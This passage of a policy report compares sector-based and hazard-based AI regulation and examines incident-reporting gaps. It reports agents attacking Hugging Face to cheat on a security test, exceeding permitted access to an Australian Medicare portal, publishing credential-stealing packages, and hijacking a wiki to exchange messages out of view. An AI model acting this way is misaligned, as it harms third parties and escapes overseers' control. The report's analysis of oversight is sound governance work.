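The counts for individual risks are more relevant to cross-cutting risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures |
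|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 38 | 10 |
| Interactions between AI agents | 9 | 1 |

All these numbers warrant caution. A bill that never advanced counts as much as a major executive order. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, coded the documents, and the researchers chose it based on a trial of only six. The study's appendix swaps the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks, which may be only an editing error but leaves some doubt about the figures for both risks. The documents end on January 20, 2026, so they do not include the June executive order on frontier models.

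Documents can discuss a risk in detail without reducing it, and general laws outside the collection may already cover a risk that it rarely mentions. Such laws probably explain much of the gap for finance. They are less likely to explain why only nine documents cover interacting agents, because few older laws deal with anything similar. Competition law might apply if two firms' agents fixed prices together, but not if they accidentally caused a shortage.

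### What twenty other governments have written

Schwab and colleagues mapped rules on general-purpose AI in twenty "middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that matter to AI governance but have no frontier developer. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals. Of these, 25 cover a single sector, and these 25 contain 97 of the 382 recorded provisions. Financial services have the most sector provisions (21), while health has eight and employment has none. Ten of the jurisdictions have no single-sector documents.

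The sector documents can have more force than their legal status suggests. All five financial documents are guidance, not law, but regulators with enforcement powers issued 15 of their 21 provisions. A bank that ignores such guidance can expect its supervisor to ask why. However, only four of the 97 sector provisions call for evaluating a general-purpose model itself, and nobody can enforce those four.

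The map also shows that some governments learn about AI incidents through reporting systems they built for other problems, such as data breaches or suspicious payments. Even a serious AI incident may not have to be reported to anyone if it involves no personal data, service outage or suspicious payment.

Even where a duty to report exists, each organization reports on its own model, product or service. Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions responsible for combining the reports across models and sectors. If ten hospitals and ten banks each had a small problem with the same model, the hospitals might report to one regulator and the banks to another, and neither regulator would see the whole pattern.

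This study has some of the same limits as the American one. It leaves out general laws that do not address general-purpose AI, as well as rules on defense and national security, which governments often keep secret. Some governments may therefore have rules on weapons that the researchers could not count.

### Four risks under both arrangements

The table asks who detects, judges and can act on four cross-cutting risks, and what each arrangement misses.

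| Risk | Arrangement | Who detects it? | Who judges it? | Who can compel a change? | What is missed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A released model finds software flaws | Sector | Firms, often after an attack | Supervisors who know the firms | Supervisors, over their own firms | Early warning, and places with weak regulators |
| | Hazard | A cyber team, often before release | The team, in general terms | The AI Office, over developers in the EU | How quickly each sector can make repairs |
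| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Sector | Hospitals, once people are ill | Health authorities | Nobody, over the developer | The danger before an attack |
| | Hazard | A biology team, often before release | Largely the same team | The AI Office, over developers in the EU | Small specialized models and downloaded copies |
| The same model screens applicants everywhere | Sector | Auditors, one employer at a time | Employment regulators and courts | Regulators and courts, mainly over employers | People whom every employer rejects |
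| | Hazard | No team at present | No team at present | Perhaps the AI Office | Nearly all of it, because discrimination is not on the lists |
| Different firms' AI agents interact | Sector | Each regulator, for its own firms | A supervisor, if all the agents are in one sector | Regulators, one firm at a time | Chains of events that cross sectors |
| | Hazard | A team that usually tests one model at a time | Nobody with the full picture | The AI Office, one developer at a time | Combinations that nobody has tested |

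Sector-based and hazard-based bodies complement each other on software flaws, as the British response to Claude Mythos showed. Dividing the work between them is less useful where no regulator has the money or authority to follow up, as with some local councils.

Hazard teams have the clearest advantage on biological weapons, since a health regulator that waits for evidence from hospitals will act too late. But they usually have no rule to apply. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions across twenty jurisdictions, of which one concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none concerned offensive hacking skills. Ninety ban a use of AI, while only 24 ban a capability. An evaluator can test for a capability before release, but a government usually discovers a forbidden use only after somebody has tried it.

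Both arrangements currently miss correlated errors among hiring tools. A government could fix this without reorganizing anything if it added discrimination to its evaluator's list of hazards and required employers to disclose which models they use.

Interacting agents are the hardest of the four. Suppose 20 hospitals each need 100 boxes of a drug a week, and their wholesaler has 2,200 boxes. Three hospitals' ordering agents double their orders as a precaution, which brings the total to 2,300. The wholesaler's agent starts rationing, so the other 17 agents double their orders too, and the total reaches 4,000. The hospitals still need only 2,000 boxes, but some wards may now run out while others fill their storerooms.

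No agent in this example has broken a rule or shown a dangerous skill. A medical regulator could examine each hospital's agent and find it cautious and sensible. If the drug company's sales agent and a bank's lending agent also reacted to the orders, the chain would span three regulators' jurisdictions. Regulators do better when all the agents are in one sector. A financial supervisor, for example, can study how trading agents at several banks affect one another.

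A hazard team would struggle to test every combination of models. Ten models form 45 pairs, so testing every pair for five hazards takes 225 tests on top of the 50 for single models. Groups of three would add 600 more. Even then, the team might not reproduce the conditions that matter, such as a wholesaler with only 10% more stock than its customers need.

### Who had to hear about the attack on Hugging Face?

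Two incidents in 2026, both caused by OpenAI's agents, test this reasoning. No government evaluator or regulator noticed either one first.

The better known incident is the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out to cheat on a cybersecurity test. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious activity, but they decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an automated attacker had broken in, KQED reported. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

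About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This was a case of interacting agents, but they all belonged to one company, so OpenAI could reconstruct the events from its own records. If the agents had belonged to five companies, each company would have had only part of the record, and perhaps no reason to think that anything serious had happened.

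California's law for such events, SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. An official from that office told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. LawAI explains why in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and its related recommendations for California. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Its broadest category covers catastrophic harm, starting at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Another category covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

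Large developers must send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. LawAI points out that a developer can limit what the office learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

The EU's duty is broader but uncertain. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The act's definition of a serious incident, which was meant for AI products, covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Harm to property is the closest match for the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers tend to read it as physical damage.

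Under the European Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches also count. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the code of practice that OpenAI signed has similar wording, and OpenAI did report the attack. Its duty to do so is less clear because the act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. The case for a duty to report is easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and went on sale on July 9, during the incident.

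OpenAI's handling of other incidents shows how much depends on a developer's reading of the law. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public collection of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It did report that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the takeover happened in the spring, and the Commission would not say when it received the report.

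Several authorities responded to the Hugging Face attack. Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published advice on July 24. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general opened an inquiry, according to *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026). The AI Office later sent OpenAI questions and has the power to take further action. No sector regulator had an obvious role, since a website that hosts AI models is not part of a traditional regulated industry.

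The legal gap in California would be fairly easy to narrow. LawAI recommends that developers report an escape or an autonomous cyberattack even if nobody is hurt, and that the duty cover all their general-purpose models, including unreleased ones. It also wants the state to have the power to investigate. A state executive order has already called for officials to propose a wider definition, and OpenAI now favors a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A wider duty would produce more reports of minor events, so the state would need people who can pick out the important ones.

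### How news of the Australian breach traveled

The second incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. When an OpenAI agent tasked with researching medical spending could not get some of the data it was looking for, it entered a government statistics portal without permission and retrieved both public and non-public information. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

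Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released to parliament:

1. On June 19, the agent entered the portal.
2. By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of billions of past runs.
3. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
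4. On September 11, the agency's staff noticed the email.
5. On September 15, they confirmed that the portal had a software flaw.
6. Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24 and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He dated the breach to July 18, but the documents released later put it a month earlier. Based on the documents' dates, OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency, 29 of them after its own staff had recorded the incident.

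OpenAI does not seem to have broken any Australian reporting deadline. Schwab and colleagues found that Australia's only incident-reporting provision for AI developers was in voluntary guidance. A duty to report leaks of personal data would probably not have applied either. LawAI notes that OpenAI has not said whether it notified the EU's AI Office.

Services Australia ran the portal, so it was able to close the site and move the data somewhere more secure. But it had no special knowledge of why an agent would behave this way or whether the agent might have tried other government websites. The AI Safety Institute was better placed to answer those questions, but it didn't hear about the incident for nine days. The failed hand-over was from the organization that suffered the incident to the specialists in the hazard, a direction governments usually think about less.

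In October an OpenAI executive apologized to a parliamentary committee, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The Australian government had already said that new AI laws were due from 2027, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that they might include compulsory reporting of breaches. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported that the government also plans a new regulator.

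A new regulator would not have detected this breach by testing a finished model, because the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. It would have needed a report from OpenAI or better monitoring of the portal. For incidents inside a developer's own systems, a clear duty to report may therefore matter more than whether the government organizes its evaluators by sector or by hazard.

### A national coordinator

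In an August 2026 essay, Bill Gates called for national bodies that could set AI priorities across government, because individual regulators might overlook risks that span several sectors. *Gates's call for AI coordination tests UK's sector-led model* (Howse, 2026) contrasts this with Britain, which had recently moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government, but still leaves regulation to sector regulators.

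A coordinator would have helped in Australia if it had given OpenAI one official address and forwarded the company's message the same day. It could also deal with the shared hiring model by asking every regulator to collect the names of the models used by the firms it oversees. An employment regulator has little reason to ask which models banks use for loans, but a coordinator could combine the answers and find that one model makes decisions about the same people in both hiring and lending.

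The main difficulty is deciding how much power to give the coordinator. Busy regulators may ignore a coordinator that can only make requests, but one that can give orders could interfere with regulators that legislatures have deliberately made independent, such as central banks. A mistake in setting priorities would also affect the whole government. If the coordinator decides that interacting agents can wait, every regulator may put off work on them at the same time.

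### Joint forums

A less ambitious option is for existing regulators to meet regularly. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the regulators of privacy, competition, communications and financial conduct. In *From principles to practice*, Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025), who work at Italy's central bank, describe similar forums in Australia, Canada and the Netherlands. They argue that no regulator can deal with AI alone and that separate efforts would duplicate work and produce conflicting rules.

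A forum costs little and needs no new law. It also reduces the number of separate conversations, since 15 regulators that talk only in pairs need 105 channels. Members can share specialists or agree on what to ask a developer that serves all their sectors. The Dutch forum has also set up a chamber on AI and algorithms with eight authorities.

Each forum can discuss only what its members know about. The British forum's four members do not include the medical regulator, the equality commission or AISI. A hospital's faulty chatbot or a biased hiring model might therefore reach the forum only through its effects on privacy, competition or consumers.

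Australia's experience shows the same problem. Since 2022 it has had a forum of its competition, communications, online safety and privacy regulators. Bot Mutiny lists the agencies running the review of the Medicare breach, and none of these regulators is among them. The forum's founders chose regulators that dealt with large digital platforms, which was sensible at the time but didn't help much when an AI agent entered a health portal.

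Adding members would fill some of these gaps, but larger meetings tend to be slower and less candid. Borgogno and Perrazzelli observe that regulators put their core duties ahead of exploratory work on new technology. A forum has to borrow its staff from those regulators, and it cannot make them act on what they learn.

### Overlap on purpose

A third approach is to have two agencies do the same job, which reformers usually treat as waste. The political scientist Martin Landau defended this approach in a 1969 article, "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". He argued that a backup can make an organization more reliable than any of its parts, as a second braking system does for a car.

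How much a second evaluation body helps depends on whether it misses the same risks as the first. If each body misses 30% of serious risks and their misses are independent, two bodies both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them, and three all miss 2.7%. If the correlation between two bodies' misses is 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5%. The second body then catches only about a third of what the first misses, compared with 70% if their misses are independent.

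AI evaluators are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because most of them depend on the same few developers for access and information. If five Australian agencies had all been waiting for OpenAI's email, they would have learned about the breach no sooner than a single agency would. A second evaluator needs its own source of evidence to be a useful backup. For example, an AI institute could test models while a health regulator collects reports from hospitals, and a third body could take complaints from the public or reports from whistleblowers.

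In "Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space" (2012), the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi observed that Congress often gives several agencies overlapping duties and seldom merges them later, so making the agencies work together is usually more realistic. They describe tools such as compulsory consultation, written agreements between agencies, and joint rules. The US environmental and road safety agencies, for example, wrote joint rules on car emissions and fuel economy.

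For AI, a legislature could require an evaluator to consult the relevant sector regulators whenever a model crosses a danger threshold, and each regulator to reply by a deadline. This would make the hand-over a duty without moving any staff. It would take time on both sides, and regulators might send routine replies if the threshold were too low.

Overlap also burdens companies. A developer might have to answer the same questions several times, or receive one order to keep its users' conversations for a safety investigation and another to delete them for privacy. The greater danger is that each regulator assumes another is watching, as AIG's supervisors did before the 2008 crisis. A legislature can reduce this risk by naming one body that must act and giving the others the right to check its work.

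The extra expense of overlap is easiest to justify for biological weapons, where a single missed risk could kill many people and nobody could undo the release of an open-weight model. It is harder to justify for a program that drafts routine letters. Overlap would do little to catch risks from interacting agents unless at least one body used a different method. Two evaluators that each test one model at a time would both miss the drug shortage, however carefully they worked.
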